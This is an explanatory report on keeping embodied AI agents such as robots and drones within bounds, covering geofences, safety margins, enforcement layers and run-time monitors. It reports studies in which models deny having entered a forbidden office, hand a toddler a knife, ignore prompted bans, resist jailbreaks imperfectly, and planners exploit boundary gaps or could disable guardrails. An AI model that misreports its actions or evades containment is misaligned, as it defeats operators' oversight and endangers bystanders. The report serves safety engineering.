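# Geofences, workspace limits and boundary penalties as containment for embodied AI agents

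## What it means to keep an embodied AI agent within bounds

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. Containing one means limiting where the machine may go and what it may do there. A boundary is any stated limit on the agent's position, movement or operation. Some boundaries are places. With a geofence, for example, a drone's software may store the coordinates of an airport and keep comparing them with the drone's estimated position. Boundaries that are not based on place are operational limits, such as a top speed, a maximum gripper force or a wind strength above which the machine may not fly.

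Factories have long put fences around robot arms that follow a fixed program. Such an arm repeats one path, so the fence has to handle little more than faults and careless people. An embodied agent chooses its path, and newer agents do this by planning steps toward a goal and revising them when something is in the way. That obstacle may be the boundary itself, so a guarantee that holds against faults may fail against a capable planner that gains from getting around the limit.

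### What embodied agents can do now

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, define physical AI as AI that acts directly in the physical world, with some autonomy and at least one actuator (a motor, gripper or other part that moves something). Their definition covers robots, drones, vehicles and automated production systems, but not AI that acts only through people.

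Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the present generation of embodied AI agents to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model that could also read images and that Google had trained to produce robot actions directly. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model because it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's latest model of this type on 10 November. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes a single model that can run anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid, and can make a robot step, squat and bend to get through cluttered spaces.

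The model has already been used in car plants, though only as a proof of concept. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in the right containers, and succeeded 96% of the time. That rate is good for sorting brackets, where a mistake probably wastes a few seconds, but it would be very poor for keeping a machine off a public path, since the machine would fail once in every 25 attempts.

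EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that, in that trial, Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. This split between planner and controller matters for containment because a limit can apply to one and not the other. For example, a speed cap in the controller applies whatever the planner requests, but instructing the planner to stay off the footpath does not stop the controller from swinging an arm over it.

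General-purpose language models can now control robots too, although they weren't built for it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package on the way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

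This is a difficult combination for anyone setting a boundary, because these models can reliably get to a place, at least in simulation, but are bad at handling what they find there. The practice routine also matters, because a model that can write itself notes about a toy piano can presumably write notes about where a fence sensor trips.

On present trends, robots will not stay clumsy. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. The company has followed five benchmarks since January 2025, and looks at how many of their tasks the best system can do reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. That share grew from 17% to 25% over one year, then reached 43% within the next three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real hardware remain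 unsolved, but a gate that contains a robot because the robot cannot work the latch will eventually stop containing it.

### A robot in a yard

Imagine a building has come down in a yard 40 m long and 25 m wide, with a public footpath along one long side and a stream along the other. A contractor sends in a wheeled robot with one arm to pick up the broken brick and concrete and carry it to a skip. A language model plans the work. It uses camera images and the robot's estimated position to choose the next piece of rubble and a route to it, then passes the plan to a controller that turns it into commands for the wheels and joints. People use the path all day, some with dogs or small children, and the stream carries anything that falls into it onto somebody else's land.

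The contractor draws the boundary at the edge of the yard. The robot crosses it when any part of the robot, or anything it carries, goes past that edge. So the robot can cross the boundary by turning with a long steel bar in its gripper, even if all its wheels are well inside the yard.

Why would such a robot leave the yard at all? The vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is a way of training a system by trial and error, gives the plainest answer. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the robot, its arm, the rubble and the passers-by are. The robot has only an estimate of the state, from its sensors. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in a modern agent it takes the form of a neural network. The *reward* is a number that the training program issues after each action, say 1 for every load that lands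 in the skip and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, while γ (gamma) is a discount factor a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a load that reaches the skip ten steps sooner counts for about 11% more. If the quickest way round a heap of concrete crosses the edge of the footpath, training will push the policy toward the footpath unless something in the reward counts against it. This can happen without the robot having a goal of escaping, because staying inside the boundary takes longer and later rewards count for less.

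A language model can find the same shortcut without having trained in the yard, because it has a picture of the heap, an instruction to finish by four o'clock and enough general knowledge to recognize that the path is flat.

### Three places for a limit

The contractor can build the limit into the yard itself, into a device between the agent and its motors, or into the agent's objective.

A physical limit, such as a wall, ditch or tether, acts on the machine's body. It needs no estimate of position and works the same whatever software is running. It can fail if someone leaves a gate open or the machine is strong enough to push through. A barrier also keeps people away from the machine. Alt and colleagues note that existing standards treat robot safety as a mechanical matter of preventing forceful collisions, so most jobs that require contact still need safety fences or similar equipment.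 Those fences rule out the close work alongside people that more intelligent robots could otherwise do.

An enforcement layer is hardware or software, separate from the agent, that blocks, alters or stops actions that would lead to a crossing. On the yard robot, it might be a small computer with its own position sensor, wired between the controller and the wheels. When the robot gets too close to the edge, this computer takes a fallback action, such as braking, driving back or cutting the power. A layer like this costs less than 130 m of wall, and the contractor can move the boundary in a minute. But it can only be as reliable as its sensing. Alt and colleagues observe that checking any physical condition requires first turning the world into data, and that the systems doing this may themselves be unsafe AI. They also expect that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could remove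 its guardrails. They present this as an intuition about advanced systems, not an observation, but an arm that can lift concrete can presumably also reach an enforcement computer on the robot's own chassis.

The last place to set a limit is the agent's objective. A developer can add a penalty during training, meaning a negative reward or counted cost for each recorded crossing, or can instruct a language model to stay in the yard. This is easy to do, and it can express limits that no wall can, such as keeping clear of the path while children are on it. But if the penalty for crossing is smaller than the reward gained from the shortcut, the best-scoring policy crosses.

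Instructions have a comparable weakness, since other people can give them too. A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to do something unsafe, for instance by passing it off as a routine task. EconoTimes reports Google DeepMind's figure of 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon, against 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. If 99.5% is the share of attempts that fail, and attempts are independent, somebody who tries 200 times from the footpath still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

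Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI system can do whatever its aims, from motivational control, which shapes those aims. Walls and enforcement layers are forms of capability control, while penalties and trained obedience are forms of motivational control. They studied an Oracle AI, a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions and has no manipulators, meaning no arms, tools or machines of its own. They also considered effects outside the box and added further conditions, including that the AI be unable to alter the definition of its box. Even so, they concluded that an oracle, though perhaps safer than an unrestricted AI, could still be dangerous.

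The main precaution, withholding manipulators, is ruled out for a robot because its owner bought it for them. That does not make the yard robot more dangerous than the oracle Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind, which was a superintelligence far beyond any human planner. The contractor's language model is nothing of the kind. A body is also in some ways easier to confine than an answer, because it has a weight, a top speed and a battery that runs down, and a good wall will stop it, whereas a reader can take an answer anywhere. But the wall confines only the machine, and the language model that plans for it may be running on a server in another country.

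### Three promises that sound alike

When a contractor tells the neighbours that a robot will stay within bounds, they may hear any of three promises: that the robot will not cross the boundary, that nothing it does will injure people or damage property beyond the boundary, or that it will not try to get around the limit.

A robot can leave its permitted area, cause harm outside it, or try to leave it, and any of these can happen without the others. A robot working in a fenced yard might brake on wet clay and slide a metre onto an empty footpath. It has then left the yard, but it has hurt nobody and its planner did not try to leave. It might pile rubble against the bank of a stream, well inside the boundary, and the bank might give way overnight, causing harm outside although the robot never left the yard. Or its planner might find that the footpath is a quicker route and send the robot to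 push at one fence panel after another. If the panels hold, the robot has tried to leave but has neither left nor harmed anyone outside.

Safety engineering has mostly focused on the machine and its immediate impact. Alt and colleagues point out that existing standards deal only with harm on impact, and give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, where the injury comes after the robot's movement has ended. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, have since produced that case in simulation. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, which a geofence around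 the kitchen would not have detected as a violation.

In another result, which directly concerns a boundary, the larger model Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not estimate how often a working robot would do this. The models also often failed to understand their surroundings, so some of the entries may have been mistakes, but the denials are harder to excuse. They show that an operator cannot rely on the agent's own account of whether the machine stayed within bounds, and that good behavior in a written test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it controls a robot.

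The effect of a limit depends on whether it is set by a wall, an enforcement layer or the agent's objective. A wall does a lot to keep the machine in, less to keep harm in, and nothing to stop the agent from trying to leave. It can even hide those attempts, since a robot that never tries to leave and one that always fails both produce zero crossings. An enforcement layer is more informative if it keeps a log, because the log will show when a planner repeatedly steers at the same stretch of the boundary. Only the objective directly affects whether the agent tries to leave, and it is the hardest of the three to inspect.

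The strength of the evidence for the other promises also depends on whether the agent tries to leave. Suppose that one metre of fence is missing from the yard's 130 m perimeter. A robot that occasionally skids into the edge at a random point will meet the gap about once in 130 skids, so a contractor who watches it for a month may well see no crossing and conclude that the fence is sound. A planner with a camera and a reason to leave will drive to the gap on its first attempt.

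## Drawing the boundary and sizing its margin

A computer cannot check or enforce an instruction like "stay in the yard" as it stands. Someone must first decide where the boundary runs, what the machine measures its position against, which parts of the machine must stay inside it, and what other limits apply while the machine works.

### Choosing what to enclose

A keep-in region is an area the machine must not leave, and a keep-out region is one it must not enter. The yard is a keep-in region, and an open drain in it would be a keep-out region. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes Safeguard, a NASA geofencing system for small and mid-sized drones that works with both. The operator loads one keep-in region per flight and as many keep-out regions inside it as the job needs. Each region is a closed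 polygon with a floor and a ceiling.

Many boundaries could be drawn as either a keep-in region or a list of keep-out regions, but only a keep-in region forbids places that nobody thought about. In *Operational Permit*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe preparing a survey drone to fly over more than 18,000 km² in and around Saxony, in eastern Germany. They found the official map data too incomplete for reliable flight planning, and at one point had to search satellite pictures for buildings that appeared on neither official nor volunteer-made maps. A keep-out list built from those maps would have omitted the buildings and so allowed the drone to fly there. For an agent that chooses its own route, it seems safer to start from a keep-in region and save keep-out regions for hazards inside it.

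The contractor next chooses a reference frame, the fixed thing from which the machine measures. The corners of the yard could be given as satellite coordinates, as distances from surveyed posts, or as a painted line that the robot's camera has to find. Drones mostly use satellite positions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets default errors of 3 m for the satellite fix and 1 m for the map in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). A total error of 4 m matters much more in a yard 25 m wide than in a field. With surveyed posts and a laser scanner, the yard robot might reduce its error to 0.3 m.

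A height limit also needs a reference level. The British aviation regulator, the CAA, accepts either height above the ground or altitude above sea level (*Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*). The choice matters in hilly terrain, where a drone that stays 100 m above its hilltop take-off point is 160 m above the ground when it crosses a valley floor 60 m lower. The German government's drone platform, dipul, warns in its *Glossary* that height above ground can quickly become inaccurate in such terrain. After flying over hills, Baader and colleagues suggested limiting a drone's shortest distance to the ground in any direction instead of its vertical height, since crewed aircraft also tend to keep clear of steep slopes.

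Because the arm and its load count as well as the wheels, the contractor also has to know how far they stick out. dipul measures a drone by the greatest distance between any two points on it, including rotors and attachments. A gripper makes this harder, because the machine changes shape whenever it picks something up. Suppose the arm reaches 1 m beyond the chassis and may hold a bar that sticks out another 1.5 m. If the enforcement layer tracks only the chassis, the contractor has to add 2.5 m to the margin on every side, even for the trips when the gripper is empty. The contractor could have the robot measure each load instead, but then the limit depends on the robot's camera. (A brick that falls out of the gripper and rolls into the stream is a separate problem, since the machine is no longer carrying it.)

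A simpler remedy is an operational limit that bans long bars near the edge. Nearly every area needs a few such limits. A margin calculated for a robot moving at 1 m/s on dry concrete is valid only while the robot is kept to 1 m/s and off wet clay. EASA therefore lists a maximum speed and a maximum wind speed next to the coordinates in its worked example of a flight area.

### Writing the boundary as a function

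All of these choices fit into one function. Let x be the state, including the robot's speed and whatever it is holding. Then define a number h(x) that is zero or more when the state is allowed and negative when it is not. The allowed set is every state for which

h(x) ≥ 0

Take a single point on the robot, p metres along the yard's long side and q metres along its short side from one corner. For that point,

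h = min(p, 40 − p, q, 25 − q)

which is the distance to the nearest edge. In the middle of the yard h is 12.5, and a metre onto the footpath it is −1. For the whole robot, h is the smallest value over every point of the chassis, arm and load. If the chassis is 2 m from the path and the end of a bar sticks out 2.5 m toward it, h is −0.5, although a position sensor on the chassis would still give a comfortable 2.

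Other limits take the same form. For a round drain with a radius of 1.5 m, h is the robot's distance from the drain's centre minus 1.5. For a speed limit of 2 m/s, h is 2 minus the speed. The robot must satisfy all the limits at once, so the overall h is the smallest of the separate values. If the contractor allows the robot to be in either of two areas, such as the yard or a loading bay next door, h is the larger of the two values. Mixing metres with metres per second does not affect the sign of h, but the parts must be put on a common scale if the size of h is to show how close the robot is to breaking a limit.

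An enforcement layer can now monitor one number and how fast it is falling, but the limit does not cover any variable left out of x. If x does not include the load, h stays positive while the bar swings across the footpath, and requiring the planner to keep h above zero does not prevent this. The computer also evaluates h at the estimated state, so if the position estimate is wrong, the robot can be outside the yard while the computed value of h is 2.

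### Factories, drones and driverless cars

Engineers in different industries have divided up space in ways that look alike and promise rather different things.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, defines three nested spaces. The *maximum space* is everything that the robot's moving parts, its tool and the workpiece could sweep through. The *restricted space* is the part they can still reach once limiting devices, such as hard stops on the joints, restrict the robot's motion. The *operating space* is the part the robot uses while running its program. For example, an arm with its tool and workpiece might be able to reach 2 m in every direction, but stops confine it to a half circle and its welding program uses only a quarter circle.

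An engineer can measure the operating space of a fixed program by running it and watching, but no one can know in advance the operating space of an agent that plans its own movements. Its arm might use a quarter of the circle for a month, then reach around the other side because a pallet is in the way. Only the restricted space still limits the arm, so people nearby should plan around that space rather than where the arm usually goes.

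In EASA's scheme for drone operators in Europe, a drone flies normally within the *flight geography*, which is surrounded by a *contingency volume*. Entering the contingency volume is always an abnormal event, and the crew must bring the drone back or land it safely. A drone that leaves through the outer edge is by definition out of control, a condition that EASA describes as one "whose outcome highly relies on providence". The crew must then start emergency procedures, which may mean ending the flight. On the ground, a *ground risk buffer* surrounds the contingency volume, and an out-of-control drone should come down within it.

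Each of these layers is a margin with a fallback action. EASA also applies them around areas excluded from the middle of the flight geography. If the operator excludes a school, for example, the school gets its own contingency volume and buffer.

For driverless cars, the corresponding idea is the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions the driving system is designed to work in. SAE International, an engineering society whose terms much of the industry uses, includes geography, time of day, weather and road type among these conditions. A company might allow its cars on certain streets at under 70 km/h, except in snow. In the notation above, the domain is the minimum of many h functions, only one or two of which depend on location. The others can change while the car stands still, for example when fog comes in and puts the car outside its domain.

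The factory's restricted space depends on a device that stops the arm. The drone's volumes depend on a calculation of how far it will travel and on a crew or computer that acts in time. An operational design domain starts as a description of the conditions the engineers had in mind, and it limits the car only if an onboard system can detect when those conditions no longer hold.

### How much room the yard robot needs

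A machine cannot stop the instant it reaches a line, so the enforcement layer has to act earlier. For a vehicle on the ground, the distance it needs is

margin = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

The robot continues at full speed during the delay, while the sensor takes a reading and the computer decides. If it then brakes at a steady rate, it stops after speed/braking seconds, and its average speed over that time is half its original speed, which gives the second term. The last term covers the possibility that the robot is nearer the edge than it has calculated.

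Suppose a robot has a delay of 0.5 s, braking of 1 m/s² and an error of 0.3 m. Adding the distance travelled during the delay, the braking distance and the error gives a margin of 1 + 2 + 0.3 = 3.3 m at 2 m/s, and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 m at 1 m/s. A 3.3 m margin on all four sides reduces a 40 by 25 m yard to 33.4 by 18.4 m. If wet clay halves the braking, the margin grows to 5.3 m at 2 m/s and 1.8 m at 1 m/s.

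| Speed | Braking | Margin | Share of yard left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1.3 m | 84% |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 3.3 m | 61% |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 m | 78% |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 5.3 m | 42% |

The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so on clay the slow robot loses little of its remaining space, while the fast one loses about a third. If the contractor cannot be sure what the ground will be like, a lower speed limit is probably the cheapest safety measure.

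The contractor doesn't have to choose one speed for the whole yard. Solving the same equation for speed gives the fastest that the robot may go at a distance d from the edge:

speed = braking × (√(delay² + 2 × (d − error) / braking) − delay)

On dry ground this allows 2 m/s at 3.3 m from the edge, 1 m/s at 1.3 m and about 0.6 m/s at 0.8 m, and the robot must stop by 0.3 m. A robot that follows this rule can work in 96% of the yard and still drive fast across the middle, but the enforcement layer now needs accurate readings of its speed as well as its position.

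The margin should be based on the worst values for braking distance, which depends on the surface, the slope and the weight of the load. The agent's planner determines all three when it picks a route and a piece of rubble. If a contractor times a few stops on dry concrete with an empty gripper, the results won't show how the robot brakes while working. The figure should come from the heaviest load on the slipperiest ground that the robot can reach. The robot will often be on the clay if the quickest route crosses it.

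### A buffer that moves with the machine

Cutting a drone's power does not stop it where it is, so NASA's Safeguard system draws three boundaries. The drone must never cross the *hard boundary*. The *terminate boundary* lies inside it, at a distance that Dill and colleagues call ε (epsilon), which is the farthest the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. The *warning boundary* is farther inside, at a distance set by ε times ρ (rho), a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals to the pilot or autopilot, which still has a chance to turn the drone round. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard can cut the motors itself, using hardware independent of the autopilot.

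Safeguard recalculates ε throughout the flight. Without wind or air resistance, a drone flying level at 10 m/s and 60 m up would take 3.5 s to fall and land 35 m farther on. Halving the speed alone cuts that distance to 17 m, and halving the height alone cuts it to 25 m. With ρ set to 1.5, the drone at full speed and height gets its warning 52 m from the hard boundary. If the pilot takes a second to react, the drone covers 10 m of the 17 m between the warning and terminate lines, but as soon as it slows down, ε shrinks and the terminate line moves closer to the hard boundary.

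This design is stronger than a fixed strip because its guarantee depends on the physics of falling rather than on the flight software braking. An agent that rushes the boundary only brings the terminate line closer to itself, since ε grows with speed. The guarantee does require ε to be a true maximum, with allowances for wind, position error and the time the relay takes to open. Dill and colleagues include several such conditions in their criteria for a trustworthy geofence. For example, position data must be accurate enough and always available, and the system must detect a coming violation early enough to act.

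On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during testing and flew into protected airspace around Washington. A margin for this kind of unplanned crossing has to cover a machine that keeps flying at whatever speed it had. If an agent could plan to cross the boundary, the margin has to cover the worst speed, height and wind that the agent could arrange.

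### Sizing a drone's flight area

Operators without a Safeguard on board usually work out fixed margins in advance. Germany's aviation authority, the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt (LBA), publishes a guide to the sums, and the official online planner follows it. According to dipul's *Volume planner instructions*, the planner starts from default values and asks for a written reason when the operator changes one. The width of the contingency volume is a sum of five distances:

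S_CV = S_GPS + S_Pos + S_K + S_R + S_CM

S_GPS is the error of the satellite fix, S_Pos is how far the drone wanders when it tries to hold still, and S_K is the error of the map. S_R is the distance it covers while the pilot reacts, and S_CM is the distance it needs for the contingency manoeuvre, which for a drone with several rotors normally means stopping. EASA gives the stopping distance as

S_CM = speed² / (2 × g × tan θ)

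where g is 9.81 m/s² and θ (theta) is the angle to which the drone can tilt back. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on the LBA's guide, uses the same formula. It is the yard robot's equation again, with g × tan θ as the braking. At a tilt of 30° that comes to 5.7 m/s², so a drone in the air can brake several times harder than a loaded robot on concrete.

With EASA's default errors of 3 m, 3 m and 1 m, a reaction time of 1 s and a tilt of 30°, a drone flying at 10 m/s needs a margin of about 26 m: 7 m for the errors, 10 m for the reaction time and 8.8 m for stopping. At 20 m/s it needs 7 + 20 + 35.3 m, or about 62 m. EASA's own example assumes a tilt of 45° and gets 22.1 m at 10 m/s. Such sums are worth redoing by hand, because the sample entry for a flight area in the same document gives 34.5 m for a drone whose listed inputs add up to 19.6 m.

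Adding the three errors together is cautious. If they were independent and random, an engineer could take the square root of the sum of their squares and get 4.4 m instead of 7 m. That would usually be enough for a machine that drifts by accident, but an agent may learn where the errors line up. For example, satellite signals bounce off tall buildings and shift the position fix. If the shift beside one wall makes the drone appear farther inside the boundary than it is, a planner that has learned this will get the full error whenever it flies there. Plain addition makes the margin 2.6 m wider, but the engineer doesn't have to show that the errors are independent and random.

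### When the ground buffer is too small

The ground risk buffer starts where the contingency volume ends. The simplest way to size it is the 1:1 rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the top of the contingency volume is high, plus half the drone's size. EASA's example is a drone 1.5 m across that flies at 10 m/s and up to 100 m. The contingency volume extends above that altitude by 1 m for altimeter error, 7 m for the climb during the reaction time and 5.1 m for the climb that follows. Its top is therefore at 113.1 m, and the buffer is 113.85 m wide. Together with the 26 m width of the contingency volume, this comes to about 140 m of ground beyond each side of the planned flight area.

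The 1:1 rule assumes that the drone comes down at 45° or steeper. A multirotor that loses power at height usually does, and EASA lets operators of such aircraft use a smaller buffer based on free fall, which in this example is 48.8 m. But the 1:1 buffer can be too short for a fast drone at low height. In free fall, the drone travels sideways by its speed times √(2 × height / g), which exceeds the height whenever the height is below 2 × speed² / g. That threshold is about 20 m for a drone at 10 m/s and 82 m for one at 20 m/s. For a multirotor at 20 m/s with a planned ceiling of 30 m, the contingency volume reaches up to about 65 m, and a free fall from there would carry the drone 73 m sideways. Air resistance would shorten this somewhat, but a 65 m buffer would still not be generous.

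The 1:1 rule badly underestimates the buffer needed for a fixed-wing drone that can glide. In EASA's example, the drone reaches a maximum height of 149.5 m and glides 20 m forward for every metre it drops, so it can glide for 2,990 m if the operator only switches off the motor. If the system also locks the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide, the 1:1 rule applies again and the buffer falls to 151 m. The choice of fallback action therefore affects the buffer far more here than any refinement of the position error would.

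Parachutes can have a milder version of the same effect. A drone under a parachute drifts with the wind, so it lands outside a 1:1 buffer whenever the wind is faster than its descent. From 113 m, sinking at 5 m/s in a wind of 8 m/s, it would drift about 180 m. The parachute softens the landing but enlarges the area where the drone could land, and Baader and colleagues note that operators have to weigh this trade-off case by case.

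The campaign in Saxony illustrates how the required margin grows with speed. The team flew a tilt-wing aircraft, which can cruise like a plane or hover, in three overlapping flight areas. At 25 m/s and up to 110 m, the aircraft had to stay about 320 m from any populated place. The distance fell to about 160 m at lower speed and below 60 m, and to about 80 m at speeds so low that the rotors carried all the weight. The slowest area covered the most ground, but the aircraft used much more energy there, which cut its range. The team also had to replace some of the LBA's assumptions. For example, the LBA assumed a thrust of twice the aircraft's weight, but this aircraft managed only about one and a half times. An operator must correct such an assumption when the aircraft falls short of it, but can choose whether to correct it for extra flying space when the aircraft does better.

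Under the default assumptions, the yard is too narrow for the contractor to inspect with a small drone. EASA considers speeds below 3 m/s unrealistic for a multirotor. At 3 m/s and a tilt of 30°, the contingency volume is 10.8 m wide with the default errors. A drone half a metre across needs another 3.3 m for free fall in the lowest flight area that EASA considers realistic. That makes 14.1 m on each side, but the yard is only 12.5 m from its centre line to its edge. To fly there, the contractor would have to close the footpath, tether the drone, or produce evidence for smaller errors and a faster reaction. EASA allows a shorter reaction time for automatic systems such as a geofence.

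### When people can walk in

All of these margins are distances to a line that stays still. If the yard has no fence, people can cross the line from the other side, and the robot has to keep its distance from somebody who is also moving. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share their workspace with people, gives the smallest safe separation as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

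S_h is how far the person walks from when the sensor should react until the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or foot can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the designer must assume the person is walking straight toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace.

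For the yard robot at 1 m/s, the delay and braking together last 1.5 s, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m. The robot covers 0.5 m before braking and 0.5 m during it, and its position error is 0.3 m. Even with a perfect sensor, so that C and Z_d are zero, the separation has to be 3.7 m, nearly three times the 1.3 m margin that was enough for a fixed line. At 2 m/s, it has to be 7.3 m. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 4.5 m in the time the robot needs to stop from 1 m/s.

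So a robot can be inside its boundary with its full margin and still be too close to someone who has wandered in. In terms of h, the separation rule is a keep-out region centred on each person. The region moves with the person and grows with the robot's speed, so no one can map it in advance. The contractor needs either a fence to keep people out or sensors that reliably find them, and the fence is easier to check.

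### In the right place under the wrong conditions

Driverless taxis rely on this kind of sensing, and a recent recall shows what can happen when one condition goes unnoticed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) contains an account by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of an incident on 20 June 2026. An empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee, after which firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. It recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and had sent them an update by 15 July.

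Zoox did not name the city in that filing. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas, while Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*, points to a garage fire in San Francisco on the same day. Zoox also did not say whether the street was within the car's permitted area, but it described the defect entirely as a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and nothing in its account suggests that the car had left that area. Even a perfect geofence around the service area would not have prevented the incident.

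This case is one of several. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (The Star, 2026) reports that the head of the regulator told driverless-car companies it had documented multiple instances of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. A month before the Zoox recall, as Barmann reports, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars failed to recognize freeway construction zones or closed ramps. Waymo also suspended its freeway service for a time. The suspension amounted to shrinking the operational design domain. If the cars cannot tell an open freeway from a closed one, the company can stop them from using freeways.

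No similar trick works for smoke, which can turn up on any street. A limit such as "do not drive into heavy smoke" has an h like any other, but something has to measure it. A second satellite receiver can check a car's coordinates without the driving software. Telling smoke from steam or a dirty lens takes much the same sort of perception that drives the car, so when that perception fails, the limit is likely to fail too. Until the new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing operational measures for avoiding active fire scenes. If those measures consist of staff marking streets as closed, they are keep-out regions drawn from outside the car, and they take effect only once somebody at the company has heard about the fire.

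## Enforcing the boundary outside the agent's control

The contractor now has a boundary and a margin, and needs a way to keep the robot within them. The seven common methods differ in how much they depend on the agent. The table starts with the one that depends on it least.

| Means | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Wall | It has no gaps, and the robot can't break it, climb it or reach over it |
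| Tether | The line and its anchor hold, and the robot can't cut or unhook them |
| Mechanical stop on a joint | The stop can take the arm's full speed and load |
| Safety-rated axis limit | The joint sensors are right, and nobody has changed the settings |
| Independent power cut-off | Its own position estimate is right, and the machine is safe without power |
| Software filter | Its position estimate and its model of the robot's motion are right, and every command passes through it |
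| Instruction in a prompt | The model understands it and puts it ahead of the task |

A tether is cheap but leaves much of a rectangular yard unused. With the post in the middle and 2.5 m allowed for the arm and a long bar, the chassis can move only within 10 m of the post, an area that covers 31% of the yard.

A mechanical stop is a steel block that a joint runs into. A safety-rated axis limit does the same job electronically. Duplicated sensors read the joint's angle, and duplicated circuits cut the drive power if the angle passes a set value, so one broken part does not remove the limit. Both devices confine an arm relative to its base, which is enough in a factory, where the base never moves. The yard robot also needs a separate control on where its chassis goes, because these devices limit only how far a bar can stick out.

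The order would change for some machines. A robot with a cutting disc could free itself from a tether in seconds but might have much more trouble reaching a sealed steel box on its own back.

### Telling the model not to

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, tested how well an instruction alone keeps a robot arm from touching a forbidden object. They gave simulated tabletop tasks to coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing programs. In each task, the prompt banned the arm from touching one object on the table, such as a wine bottle or a mug. An agent running GPT-6 Astra moved the object in about two thirds of its episodes. It identified the object correctly and restated the ban, but still took the shortest route. The researchers counted any movement of more than 1 mm, so some of these were light touches. They suggest that the length of the conversation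 is partly responsible, because the ban is tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) back by the time the arm gets close to the object.

Moving the check outside the model made a large difference. In the new version, a separate vision model draws a box around the forbidden object, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. A program rejects any route that would take the gripper, or anything it is holding, into the box, and the agent has to try again. Another routine chooses the side from which the gripper approaches. With these additions, the agent avoided the object in 91.9% of episodes and completed 81.2% of its tasks, up from 50%, so enforcement need not reduce performance if the planner can respond when a route is rejected. But the arm still hit something in about one in 12 episodes, which would be far too often beside a footpath.

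### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Nobody can check in advance every decision that a large neural network will make. Run-time assurance, whose classic form is the simplex architecture, makes that unnecessary. A monitor switches control of the motors between a complex controller, which handles normal operation, and a simple backup, which does one thing reliably, such as braking. On the yard robot, the monitor would continually compare the distance to the edge with the margin for the current speed. At 2 m/s on dry ground, it would switch to braking 3.3 m from the edge.

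If the backup can keep the robot inside the boundary from where it is now, and the monitor always hands over control before that stops being true, the robot never gets out. Neither condition depends on how the planner behaves, so the result holds whether the planner is sound, faulty or actively trying to leave. An engineer has to check only the monitor, the backup and the switch that hands over control, which might come to a few thousand lines of code instead of billions of network weights.

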